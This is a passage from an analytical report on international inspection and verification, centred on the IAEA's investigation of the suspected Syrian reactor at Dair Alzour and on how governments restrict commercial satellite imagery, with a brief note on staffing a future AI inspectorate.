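Funding posts from the regular budget does the most to reduce donors' influence, and it is not very expensive. In the Swedish plan, analysis for a four-person imagery unit would have cost about half a per cent of the 1996 safeguards budget. Persuading member states to approve the posts every year is harder. An inspectorate could first use its regular budget for the people who interpret images and assess tips, and leave donors to pay for software developers and short projects.

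In-house training addresses the shortage itself, but slowly. It also gives the inspectorate more candidates from countries without spy satellites, where the experience is otherwise hard to get. Budlong-Sylvester and Pilat doubt that one person has time both to inspect declared plants and to investigate inconsistencies well, which is a reason to train some people mainly as investigators. The training is wasted if the people who receive it have to leave after three years.

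Mixed-nationality teams are inexpensive and easy to explain to a suspicious government. They work best when no member comes from the country that supplied the tip. Nationality is a weak indicator of independence, though, because analysts from five countries who all took the same American course may make the same mistake. The team also needs at least two people who can interpret the evidence, or the others will defer to the one who can.

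Cooling-off periods could require a former intelligence officer to wait a year before assessing tips from their old employer, and a departing analyst to wait before joining an intelligence service. The second wait would be hard to enforce once the analyst is home. For new arrivals, a one-year ban on all sensitive work would take up half of a two-year contract, so it would make more sense to bar them only from cases that involve their former employer.

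Written dissent takes almost no effort. An analyst who disagrees with a finding would attach a short explanation, which every later reviewer would have to read. The American intelligence estimate on Iraq of October 2002 included a dissent from the State Department's analysts, who called the reports of uranium purchases in Africa "highly dubious". They were right, but their dissent did not change the decision to go to war. A dissent helps only if the people who make the final decision take it seriously, but without one they may never learn that their own staff disagreed.

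An AI inspectorate would have the same trouble recruiting, with companies as well as governments. Many of the people who know how a large training run uses a data centre work for a few American and Chinese developers, which the inspectorate would have to inspect, and they earn far more than international civil servants. The inspectorate would probably have to borrow some of these experts at first, so before they arrive it would need rules on who pays them and which cases they may work on.

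## How did the IAEA check the report of a Syrian reactor?

In 2008 the IAEA's inspectors, imagery analysts and trade analysts had to work out together what had stood on a levelled site in the desert of eastern Syria. The United States said the site had held a nuclear reactor, while Syria said it had held a military building with no nuclear purpose. The agency took three years to reach a finding and could not confirm it on the ground until 2026.

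### One day at the site

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, though Israel did not publicly admit the raid until March 2018. The building stood near the Euphrates, at a place the IAEA calls Dair Alzour and many others call Al Kibar. In October 2007 the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington group that had identified Natanz, found the building on commercial satellite images and suggested that it was a reactor. By then Syria was clearing away the ruins.

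The United States gave the IAEA its information in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, and published much of it the same month. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008) records the allegation that the building was a reactor that was not yet running and had not been loaded with nuclear material. Governments later alleged that North Korea had helped build the reactor and that three other places in Syria supported it.

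They also said it was a gas-cooled graphite reactor like the one at Yongbyon. Graphite slows neutrons so well that such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so its owner doesn't need an enrichment plant. This type of reactor is also good at making plutonium. One of the alleged size, 25 megawatts of heat, would make between 6 and 7 kilograms of plutonium a year if it ran for 300 days. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb.

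On 2 May the IAEA asked to visit Dair Alzour and the three other sites. Syria agreed only to a visit to Dair Alzour. Satellite images showed that the other three sites were landscaped and large containers were removed shortly after the request. The IAEA acknowledged that this might have had nothing to do with the reactor.

Inspectors spent a single day at Dair Alzour, 23 June 2008. Syria let them into every building still standing and let them take samples, but gave them no documents about the building Israel had destroyed. When the agency proposed another visit, Syria first postponed it and then said everything depended on the sample results. The agency supplied the results in October but still got no second visit. ElBaradei, then Director General, complained to the Board that the bombing and the late arrival of the information had severely hampered the agency.

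### Where the evidence came from

In May 2011, under ElBaradei's successor Yukiya Amano, the agency gave the Board its full assessment. In that report, the agency was unusually open about where each piece of evidence came from, so readers can sort the evidence by source.

| Evidence | Origin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the building | Commercial images from 2001 to 2007 | Other buildings can be as large |
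| Rooms inside it | Images from two states; one radar image that the IAEA bought | The radar image had limited resolution |
| Reactor vessel | Photographs that a state released | Hard to prove where and when someone took them |
| Cooling water | Inspectors' own observations, with satellite images | Pumps have many uses |
| Clearance of the site | State images for the first weeks, commercial images from 24 October 2007 | A state might also hide an ordinary military secret |
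| Uranium particles | The IAEA's own samples, which member states' laboratories analysed | Nobody could trace the uranium to its source |
| Purchases | Shipping documents and other records, mostly of undisclosed origin | All the goods have non-nuclear uses |

The commercial images showed that construction began between 26 April and 4 August 2001 and continued until August 2007. Analysts also used them to measure the building, which was about the right size for a reactor like Yongbyon's, including the large part below ground. From above it looked like a plain box, and a photograph from a member state supported the American claim that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise its shape. As at Fordow, the IAEA could have bought such images for years but had no reason to order them, and it might not have recognised a reactor in them.

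The most specific evidence of a reactor came from images that two states took shortly after the strike, when the bombs had exposed the inside of the building. They showed a large central hall, a cylindrical shield, rooms for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. In 2008 the agency reported that no company could sell it a high-resolution image from the period immediately after the strike. The first one it could get was taken on 24 October 2007, 48 days after the bombing, and showed that large-scale clearing and levelling had already taken place.

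By 2011 the agency had found a partial substitute, a radar image taken shortly after the building was destroyed. Within the limits of its resolution, the image agreed with the two states' pictures. This comparison is a useful test because a crude forgery, such as a ruin of the wrong shape, would probably have failed it, but it is much less useful for confirming a fuel pond.

The agency wanted to show Syria the images behind its questions, but it could do so only to the extent that the governments that supplied them allowed. In its first report, it had to ask those governments for permission to share the images, as well as for more images.

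The agency estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels, partly from photographs of the reactor vessel supplied by a government that was accusing Syria. Its report is cautious about the photographs, describing them only as "not inconsistent" with its other measurements.

### The pumps by the river

The best evidence the agency gathered itself concerned cooling water. Continuously removing 25 megawatts of heat from a reactor takes about 600 litres of river water a second if the water warms by 10°C. During their visit, the inspectors examined the pumps at the river and on the site, and the agency concluded that the pumps had enough capacity for a reactor of that size.

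Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometres to the east. The agency could test this explanation because it knew that, before the strike, pipes had connected the pumps to the destroyed building and not to the treatment plant. A second pipe led from the building back to the river and came out downstream of the pump house, where any warm water it discharged would not be pumped in again. After the strike, Syria removed parts of the return pipe and laid a large new one to the treatment plant.

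Syria also argued that the area had too little electricity for a reactor. But the inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps working. The pumps alone drew a significant fraction of the power such a reactor would need. The agency called the supply only "possibly sufficient".

By then Syria had said that the building was related to missiles, but a missile building would not need so much river water. The agency also considered the building's shape, its materials and whether its openings were suitable for moving missiles, and judged that it was unlikely to have been meant for assembling, storing or launching them. The agency could tell from the pumps, without anyone's intelligence, that Syria's account of them was wrong, although they did not prove that there was a reactor.

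### Graphite and barite

Trade evidence was weaker. Syrian organisations had tried to buy pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a heavy mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation. Syria said the graphite was for the steel industry, the pumps for civil water purification, and the barite for shielding radiation therapy rooms (Albright and Brannan, *IAEA Report on Syria*, June 2009).

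The agency could check Syria's explanation that the barite was for hospital treatment rooms. Syria's atomic energy commission had bought the mineral between 2002 and 2006, but the shipping documents gave its intended use as acid filtration. The commission also stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed the building and left the rest of the order uncollected, although hospitals would presumably still have needed the barite. The agency concluded only that it could not exclude a nuclear purpose, which is about as much as a purchase of a common mineral can support.

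### How to read a speck of dust

The samples were the evidence the agency controlled most, and they caused the longest argument. Inspectors on such a visit carry kits of gloves, bags and cotton cloths about 10 centimetres square, packed in a clean room by technicians. The inspectors put on fresh gloves for each sample and seal it in more than one bag, because a few specks of uranium from an inspector's last visit to a fuel plant could ruin the result. They usually wipe the same place with several cloths so that the agency can keep some in reserve. Outdoors they can also collect soil. Albright and Brannan describe the samples from Dair Alzour as soil from around the destroyed building.

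The samples go first to the IAEA's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff replace the labels with code numbers that hide the country of origin, and screen the samples for radioactivity. They then send portions to the Network of Analytical Laboratories, a group of qualified laboratories in member states including the United States, Russia, France, Britain and Japan.

A laboratory can measure uranium in two ways. Dissolving the whole sample gives an average, which may mostly reflect dirt from the surroundings. Analysing single particles is slower but reveals much more. A technician transfers the dust to a small disc and fires a beam of ions at it, which knocks atoms off each particle. A mass spectrometer then sorts those atoms by weight and counts the uranium-235 and uranium-238 atoms. An electron microscope shows a particle's shape and which other elements it contains.

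A particle contains more than enough uranium for this. A ball of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about 6 trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 90 million of those atoms are uranium-235.

The results counted as independent because no single government controlled them. IAEA inspectors took the samples, several laboratories measured portions of them, and the agency compared the results. To support the American accusation with a false result, the American laboratory would have had to recognise samples with no country name on them, and laboratories elsewhere would have had to report the same false result. However, splitting the samples does not protect against contamination in the field, which would reach every laboratory, so inspectors take great care with gloves when collecting samples.

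### Syria's missile explanation

The laboratories found what the IAEA called a significant number of particles of natural uranium. The uranium was "anthropogenic", meaning that people had processed it chemically, so it had not simply come from the local soil.

In a letter of 11 November 2008, Syria made two objections. The first was that the particles were few: one sample held three, and four others from within 30 metres held none. So few particles are weak evidence on their own. But dust settles unevenly, especially on ground that bulldozers have just turned over, so clean samples nearby do not disprove a positive one. The IAEA also reported in February 2009 that further tests at several laboratories had found more particles. None of them matched any uranium that Syria had declared.

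Syria's other objection was that the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles. Some weapons do contain uranium, because it is very dense. They normally use depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, which contains only 0.2 or 0.3 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. The agency found that the isotopes, chemistry and shape of the particles did not match those expected from uranium weapons, and judged the chance that missiles had brought them to be "low".

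Neither government helped to settle the matter. Israel replied in one sentence that it could not have been the source, and gave no details of the weapons. Syria never let inspectors sample the debris or the remains of the missiles, although sampling them was the obvious way to prove its explanation.

The particles also posed a small problem for the accusers. If nobody had yet put nuclear material into the reactor, it was unclear why there was uranium on the site. Workers or equipment might have carried it from a place where Syria was making fuel, or someone might have brought fuel to the site early. In 2011 the agency still said that it did not know where the particles came from.

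A second discovery shows how easily an analyst can connect the wrong facts. Routine samples from 2008 revealed undeclared natural uranium in the shielded cells where staff handle radioactive material at Syria's small research reactor in Damascus. Albright and Brannan reasonably asked whether Syria had taken uranium meant for Dair Alzour and used it in Damascus to rehearse reprocessing. Syria's first explanation failed when the agency tested it with more samples. Syria then said that staff had made tens of grams of a uranium compound from yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate produced at a plant in Homs. In April 2011 inspectors sampled the yellowcake at Homs, and the results were consistent with that account. Syria had broken the reporting rules in Damascus, but no evidence tied the uranium there to the destroyed building at Dair Alzour.

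### "Very likely"

The IAEA's May 2011 report concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. A footnote explains that absolute proof is impossible in safeguards, so the agency has to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the information it has. The agency said it did not know enough about the three other places to assess them.

The IAEA's conclusion rested partly on evidence from governments. Without it, the agency would still have had a building of the right size, a cooling system with no other plausible use, processed uranium that Syria could not explain, a coarse radar image and a site that Syria had hurriedly levelled. That is enough to show that Syria was hiding something with a nuclear connection, and a reactor would have been the best guess. It is probably not enough to call a reactor "very likely", because the shield, the heat-exchanger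 rooms and the pond appeared in states' images. The inspectors also would not have gone to Dair Alzour without the American tip.

On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council. The vote was much closer than the one on Iran in 2005. Russia and China voted against, and the Council took no action. Some governments saw little urgency in the case because the building had been gone for almost four years.

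### What the dust still showed in 2024

Civil war then stopped the investigation. In February 2012 Syria said it would give the agency a detailed answer later, but it did not. Analysts kept watching the sites by satellite. According to the IAEA's August 2024 report, the next progress came in March 2024, when Grossi met President Bashar al-Assad in Damascus and they agreed to reopen the questions. Inspectors took samples at two of the three related locations that June and at the third in October, but did not sample the reactor site. The agency had requested these visits in May 2008, and Assad's government allowed them before rebels overthrew it in December 2024.

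The agency gave the results to the new government on 4 June 2025 and to the Board in September. At one of the three locations, the laboratories had found many particles of processed natural uranium. Some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel, as Shetty (2025) also reports in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*. The new officials told the agency they knew of nothing that would explain the particles. Inspectors had already returned to the same location for more samples on 5 June, according to the IAEA's report of September 2025.

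This was an impressive result for environmental sampling. In 2008, satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of containers at these locations, and the agency could say only that the locations looked relevant. Sixteen years later, one of them still had enough dust for samples to show what sort of work people had done there. But the samples could not show how much uranium Syria had processed or where it had gone.

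### The store of uranium

On 17 July 2026 Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site it had never declared and invited the agency to inspect it. Grossi praised this as a "courageous decision", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Washington brought in the IAEA only after Israel saw movements at the site and suspected that Syria was trying to reach nuclear material stored there. According to its Israeli and American sources, Israel had bombed the entrances to the store, called "Site 99", soon after Assad fell. Israel had been closely monitoring it for about two years and had discussed it with the United States for more than a year. When the Americans raised it, Syrian officials said they had not known there was nuclear material at the site.

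The dates and contents make it almost certain that Site 99 is the place in Syria's letter. If so, national intelligence services again found the site first and kept the information from the agency for a long time. Throughout that time, the agency was working on the Syrian file and had results from one location that pointed to fuel production, while two of its member states knew where leftovers from the project were.

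The governments knew less about what was in the store. An American official told Axios that it held yellowcake and other residue, but inspectors found uranium metal there. The agency's confidential report to member states on 1 September put the total at around 73 tonnes. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste.

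That figure allows a rough check on the agency's 2011 assessment. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of uranium in roughly 800 channels. At the same loading, the 843 channels the agency estimated for the Syrian reactor would hold about 53 tonnes. The store therefore contained almost exactly one full load of fuel for the reactor the agency had described fifteen years earlier, partly from photographs it could not verify.

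In the same report, the IAEA explained what the three related locations were for, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The first was for converting uranium or making fuel. The second and third were temporary stores for construction materials, and Syria had planned to reprocess fuel at the third. In August inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations, and the agency was still waiting for sample results.

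Syria had begun to dig at Dair Alzour itself. Inspectors who went there on 29 August saw the buried cooling system and confirmed that it was "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". Nobody had reported reaching the core, which may be why news reports differ on how certain the agency is. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, wrote that the agency had confirmed a reactor under construction, while Murphy's second report (2026), *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, kept the older wording, "very likely". The stronger version seems justified, because Syria has now given the agency design information for the reactor, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) describes the finding without "likely".

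Inspectors verified 73 tonnes of uranium metal themselves, and the new government could hardly have faked that much. Its word alone would have been weak evidence, because a new government has reasons to blame the old one. The uranium is now under the agency's seals and surveillance, and Syria has said that the material will stay in the country.

### How well did the 2011 finding hold up?

The agency's main finding was right, including the type of reactor. The agency was also right to reject the story about missiles and to ask about the three other locations. This is a very good record for an investigation that had one day at the site and no cooperation afterwards. It should make governments more willing to accept a "very likely" finding that rests on several kinds of evidence.

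The agency learned much less from remote analysis about everything other than the reactor. Until inspectors got access, it could not say what the three locations were for, where Syria had made the fuel, or how much uranium there was. The uranium mattered most because the fuel still existed in 2011, when the reactor was already rubble. For almost nineteen years, through a civil war, enough uranium for a reactor core lay in Syria outside safeguards. Satellite images could not have shown it, and the dust samples did not show how much there was.

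On 9 September 2026 the Board agreed by consensus to end the finding of non-compliance. *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe* (Zappei, 2026) reports that the resolution encourages Syria to continue the excavation and asks Grossi to keep the Board informed. Britain agreed to take the subject off the regular agenda but told the Board there was "a wider story to be told", including where the uranium had come from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). Britain and the European Union urged Syria to accept an additional protocol, which it still does not have.

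The reactor's purpose is also unsettled. Grossi said its design was very efficient at producing material for nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told AFP there was "no evidence of any weapons programme" in Syria and suggested that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea. Both views could be right, since a reactor in Syria could be well suited to making plutonium for another country's weapons. More records or witnesses from North Korea's side might settle the question. Grossi said that nobody had so far asked him to investigate North Korea's part (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

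## Can a government cut off commercial satellite images?

After Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor, no company could sell the IAEA a sharp image of the ruins from the following weeks. An inspectorate has a different problem when a satellite has taken the image and the company won't hand it over. Every company that sells satellite images is under some government's jurisdiction, and that government can keep the images from other customers in four ways:

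- It can order the company to stop taking or selling them, under the terms of the company's licence. This power is called shutter control.
- It can buy all the images of a place, so that nobody else gets them.
- It can ask the company to withhold them. The company may legally refuse, but it may also need that government's contracts.
- It can limit how much detail the images show.

A government may also settle for a delay, which New Space Economy (2026) considers as important a form of control as resolution.

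### The American rules

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, American operators of private imaging satellites need a licence from the Commerce Department. A 1994 presidential directive made clear that the government could order licence holders to limit their images during a crisis. Such an order largely avoids legal challenges over press freedom because it goes to a satellite company and not to a publisher, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an investigation by the American journalism magazine CJR. The Act also requires companies to offer any government the unprocessed images of its own territory on reasonable terms, but an inspectorate has no similar legal claim to images of the states it inspects.

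CJR reports that, as of May 2026, the United States had never formally used shutter control. When the United States went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to all of the satellite's images of Afghanistan, reportedly for about $1.9 million a month. With only one seller, this was cheap and needed no legal order. Buying exclusive rights would be much harder today, because companies in many countries sell images as sharp as Ikonos's.

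The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available elsewhere. For years regulators applied this as a fixed limit of 2 metres, at which a large truck is a row of about six pixels. They changed the limit to 0.4 metres in 2020, after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered sharper images than the old limit allowed, according to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website. Half-metre images from France's Pléiades satellites had by then been on sale for about eight years, so the old limit had long hurt American companies while hiding little from customers who could pay for French images.

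The Commerce Department also rewrote its general rules in 2020 and now sorts satellite systems into three tiers. A system belongs in the lowest tier if foreign companies sell substantially the same images, and the government gives up shutter control over it. The government keeps that power over systems whose images are available only from American companies or from a single company. Any order must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary".

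These limits apply only to formal orders. An official who asks a company for a favour doesn't have to define the smallest area or set an end date. The government can also make informal requests about satellites in the lowest tier, where it has no power to give orders. The 2020 reform narrowed the government's legal power, which may have made informal requests more attractive.

### Rules in other countries

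Companies elsewhere are subject to similar powers, although the person who decides and the test they apply vary.

| Country | Legal basis | Who decides | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Space Operations Act, 2008 | The prime minister's defence and security secretariat | Suspend or delay images, reduce their quality or exclude an area |
| Germany | Satellite Data Security Act, 2007 | The federal export control office | Refuse a permit for any order that the seller's check marks as sensitive |
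| Canada | Remote Sensing Space Systems Act, 2005 | The foreign minister or the defence minister | Order a company to interrupt or restrict its service |
| China | Administrative rules, with no general space law | State agencies | Instruct companies, several of which have state owners |

The German system would suit an inspectorate best. The seller has to check each order for images from sensitive satellites against several criteria, including the image's detail, location and age, and who the customer is. An international body with good security could in principle receive an image that the seller would have to refuse to a customer it doesn't know. In China, an outsider would find it very hard to predict a refusal, because a state agency can instruct a company it partly owns without publishing anything.

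France had restricted images well before its 2008 law. During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the French company Spot Image stopped general sales of images of the region. A government can also approach companies it does not license. CJR notes that in May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with several unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory, because it feared Russia was using the images.

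### What happened to images of Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, news organisations used commercial images to document damage to American bases. They also showed that American forces had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people. Many of the images came from Planet Labs, the company whose daily pictures the IAEA had used during the pandemic. Planet then restricted access in three steps:

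- On 6 March it began holding back new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days.
- On 11 March it extended the delay to 14 days and added the whole of Iran.
- On 4 April it announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those it had taken since 9 March.

Planet said it had decided on the 14-day delay after talking to experts inside and outside the government. When it imposed the indefinite ban, Planet told customers by email that the US government had asked all providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery". It expected the policy to last until the war ended (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). Until then, it would release images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

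Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar, told Shakil that the government had not contacted it. This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that all providers had received the request. Officials may have seen no need to ask Vantor, because it already had its own controls for parts of the Middle East. These limit who can order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces are operating, or which their adversaries are targeting.

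Neither company needed a legal order. Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who uses satellite images to monitor wars, explains in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that this is because the American government is their biggest customer. Defence and intelligence work is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, growing by more than 50 per cent in 2025.

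### What applies in December 2026?

The trade publication SatNews reported on 5 July that Planet had restored access to its images of the Middle East (*Breaking Orbital Silence*, 2026). The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July.

Several outlets reported American restrictions again in November, but their reports do not show that a second ban followed the restrictions that began in March. They all rely on one opinion video by Ballinger and Toombs, which the *New York Times* published on 11 November. In it Ballinger describes a blackout lasting "much of this year", which fits the March restrictions. Some outlets still presented the restrictions as new. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), for example, describes "new pressures" on the companies. The same article carries a Planet photograph of a Saudi airport from 18 September,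 so at least some images of the Gulf were reaching the press by the autumn.

Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (29 November 2026) states that Planet had partially restored access. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December the Israeli news site NEWSru still described the limits in the present tense, but it too relied on the *New York Times*. As of early December, Planet most likely sells some recent images of the region, though fewer than before March, and Vantor most likely still applies its own controls. The exact areas and delays are unclear.

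The limits could soon become more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. A contract condition would give officials more control than a request does, and it would not have to meet the tests the 2020 rules set for a licence order.

It is also unclear how far the restrictions affected the IAEA. The agency has used images from both companies, and Planet's exception for urgent needs or the public interest could well have covered it. The vehicles it noticed at the Isfahan tunnels appeared in images taken before the war, at least a month before Planet's first delay. Even if the agency kept full access in the spring, others did not. An exception for the inspectorate alone would preserve its evidence but leave most of its member states unable to check what it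 told them.

### The European delay

In July, news spread that Europe was holding back satellite images at the request of the United States. The images come from Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, which provides its Sentinel satellite images for free. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images' release* (2026) described a 24-hour delay for images "over the Gulf".

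The delay was real but much narrower than the headlines implied. According to the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), the United States made a formal diplomatic request on 26 May. A committee of member states' ambassadors supported it on 10 June, and the Council adopted the decision on 13 July. The decision, which has no end date, requires the European Commission to withhold radar images from Sentinel-1 and optical images from Sentinel-2 for 24 hours after the satellites record them.

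An annex to the EU's decision gives the coordinates of the five corners of the area covered by the delay, although Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* says that the EU did not publish the boundary. The corners enclose about 105,000 square kilometres of open sea, south of Iran and Pakistan and east of Oman. The nearest corner is about 400 kilometres from the Strait of Hormuz, and Isfahan is more than 1,000 kilometres away. The delay makes it harder to follow ships, presumably including American warships, but does not affect images of any nuclear site.

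On 29 July, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) declared the decision's publication null and void without giving a reason. This did not cancel the delay, because the correction applies to the publication and does not mention the measure itself. A Council of the EU list includes an item on publishing the decision, dated 20 July, six days after the decision appeared, so it may have been published before the Council approved publication. According to Geoawesome, the Commission has said the delay will last as long as necessary.

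A one-day delay would rarely matter to an inspectorate. Copernicus only promises to publish images within 24 hours, although in 2023 radar images usually appeared in under three hours. The precedent matters more, because the EU accepted an ally's request to restrict a public service that many people had treated as unconditional, and its rules would allow it to do the same over land.

### How good were the security reasons?

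Commercial images can help an enemy in wartime. Around the first day of the war, an Iranian drone killed six American service members at a port in Kuwait. With a fresh image, Iran might find aircraft parked in the open or an air-defence battery that had moved, or learn that an earlier strike had missed.

There is little evidence that American companies supplied such images. CJR found none in May, and Iran had other sources. Iran had acquired a Chinese-built satellite in 2024, and on 8 May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying it with images. In September SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) identified Russia as another source. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that when American companies stopped selling, competitors in China and elsewhere quickly offered images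 of the same places. The ban may still have delayed Iran's access to images or reduced their detail, but it probably hurt journalists and aid workers more.

The length of the ban is harder to defend. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that "a two-week delay solves the targeting problem". He suspected that the government was embarrassed by what the images had revealed. Lair is right about targets that move, but images of damage to a fixed site stay useful to an attacker for longer, since a ruined radar may take months to replace. There was therefore some case for withholding images of bases for more than two weeks.

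There was much less reason to withhold images of Iran itself. The Iranian government can see its own nuclear sites from the ground, so a ban on those images mainly keeps them from everyone else. An image might reveal foreign troops inside Iran, but a short delay in releasing it would usually be enough to protect them.

An inspectorate's needs are therefore fairly easy to reconcile with military secrecy, because it seldom has to see an image within hours and can keep what it receives confidential. But it needs images sooner when someone can move material quickly. If a truck is taking enriched uranium out of a tunnel, an image that arrives two weeks later shows only that the truck has gone.

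### Buying from several countries

The simplest remedy is to hold contracts with companies under different governments. This partly worked for journalists in 2026. When Planet stopped supplying them, they bought high-resolution images from Airbus in France, at a few hundred dollars each, and others through resellers in Germany, South Korea and Australia. But Airbus would not tell the Columbia Journalism Review its policy for the region, saying only that it followed sanctions, export controls and other rules.

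Suppliers in allied countries may all withhold or delay images at the same time. The EU was not at war with Iran, yet it agreed to delay its images at the United States' request. To guard against this, an inspectorate would also need a supplier that Washington cannot easily influence, probably a Chinese one. But banks may refuse to process payments to a company under US sanctions, and a Chinese company is unlikely to sell images of a Chinese site that Beijing wants to hide.

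The inspectorate should choose its satellite image suppliers separately for each country it inspects, with at least one outside the influence of that country's government and one outside the influence of that country's main accuser.

An inspectorate should also buy its own images. In March 2025, when President Trump paused aid to Ukraine, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the American government had bought. The companies still had the images, but Ukraine had been getting them through the American government's account. A donor that pays for an inspectorate's images could cut off its access in the same way.

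### Free images

Copernicus kept publishing images of Iran and the Gulf throughout the war. Journalists used them to reveal a suspected oil spill near Iran's Kharg Island, and the research group Bellingcat used Sentinel-1 radar to map likely damage across the region. Sentinel-2's sharpest pixels are 10 metres wide, so its images can show that a large building is gone but rarely what happened to it.

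Coarse images can also help to authenticate sharper ones. Iranian state-affiliated media published 128 satellite pictures of damage at American bases, which *Washington Post* reporters had reason to distrust. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) explains that the reporters checked 109 of the pictures against coarser Sentinel-2 images, and the pictures appeared genuine. The *Post* eventually counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

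An inspectorate could use the same method on images that come with a tip. A forger would have to make the sharp picture match what an independent satellite recorded on the same day at 10-metre resolution. The method does not reveal what the supplier left out. In older Planet images, the reporters found ten damaged structures that did not appear in Iran's pictures.

Free programmes can also lose satellites or funding. Sentinel-1B failed in 2021, leaving its twin to provide Europe's radar coverage alone (European Commission, 2026). The Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next satellite in the American Landsat series and asked NASA whether companies could take over the work. If companies did, one of the two main sources of free images could face the same commercial pressure as Planet.

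### An archive of its own

An inspectorate can protect itself against future restrictions by storing images before it needs them. Old images helped the IAEA date the construction at Fordow and showed it the Syrian building before it was bombed. But in both cases the IAEA was lucky that a company had taken the images and was still willing to sell them.

The inspectorate would have to download each image when it became available, store it on its own computers, and have a contract that lets it keep using the image after the subscription ends. Access to a company's online archive is not enough, because restrictions can apply to images already taken. Planet's ban of 4 April reached back to images taken almost four weeks earlier, and Vantor's controls also apply to existing pictures.

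Suppose the inspectorate bought one image a month of each of 200 sites, at an illustrative price of $300 an image. It would get 2,400 images a year for $720,000, whereas the Swedish plan of 2000 allowed $900,000 for 244. New images taken to order would cost more. Regular buying would also hide the inspectorate's interests, because the supplier could learn little from an order for 200 sites about which one worries the analysts.

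The weakness of an archive is that someone must choose which sites to include. The IAEA could not have listed Fordow before it knew the place existed. Copernicus and Landsat partly fill that gap because they photograph nearly all land, whether or not anyone has asked. No archive can show what happens after a supplier stops delivering images.

### A duty to supply images

International law currently does little to help. Under principles on remote sensing that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1986, a state should be able to get images of its own territory on fair terms and at a reasonable cost. The principles are not binding and give inspectorates no rights.

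The members of a new agreement could promise not to obstruct the inspectorate's supply of images. The American and Soviet promises not to interfere with each other's satellites are a precedent. The new promise would have to cover informal requests, contract conditions, exclusive purchases and resolution limits, because a ban on formal orders alone would not have covered anything the United States did in 2001 or 2026. It should probably also allow images to be delayed briefly during a war, since a government is more likely to keep a promise that doesn't endanger its soldiers.

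Enforcement would be difficult because officials can make a request by telephone. The inspectorate could require its suppliers to explain any refusal in writing and report the refusals to its members. A government determined to hide something would still do so, but the other members would know roughly where images were missing.

### Satellites of its own

An inspectorate with its own satellites could decide where to point them and what to do with the pictures. It might not need a national licence. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for supervising their companies in space, but it also provides for international organisations that operate there themselves, as the European weather agency Eumetsat does.

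Others would still build and launch the satellites, a dependence Kelevitch describes among countries in and around the Gulf that already have them. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites with a resolution of 25 centimetres and decides for itself what they photograph, but it makes them with the Finnish company Iceye and so depends on Finland for designs. Pakistan launched five satellites in sixteen months, all on Chinese rockets. Kelevitch concludes that all the Gulf has done is "change creditors", but the Emirates gained more than that. Finland could refuse to help with the next satellite, but it would struggle to stop the existing ones, whereas Planet's customers lost access with one email.

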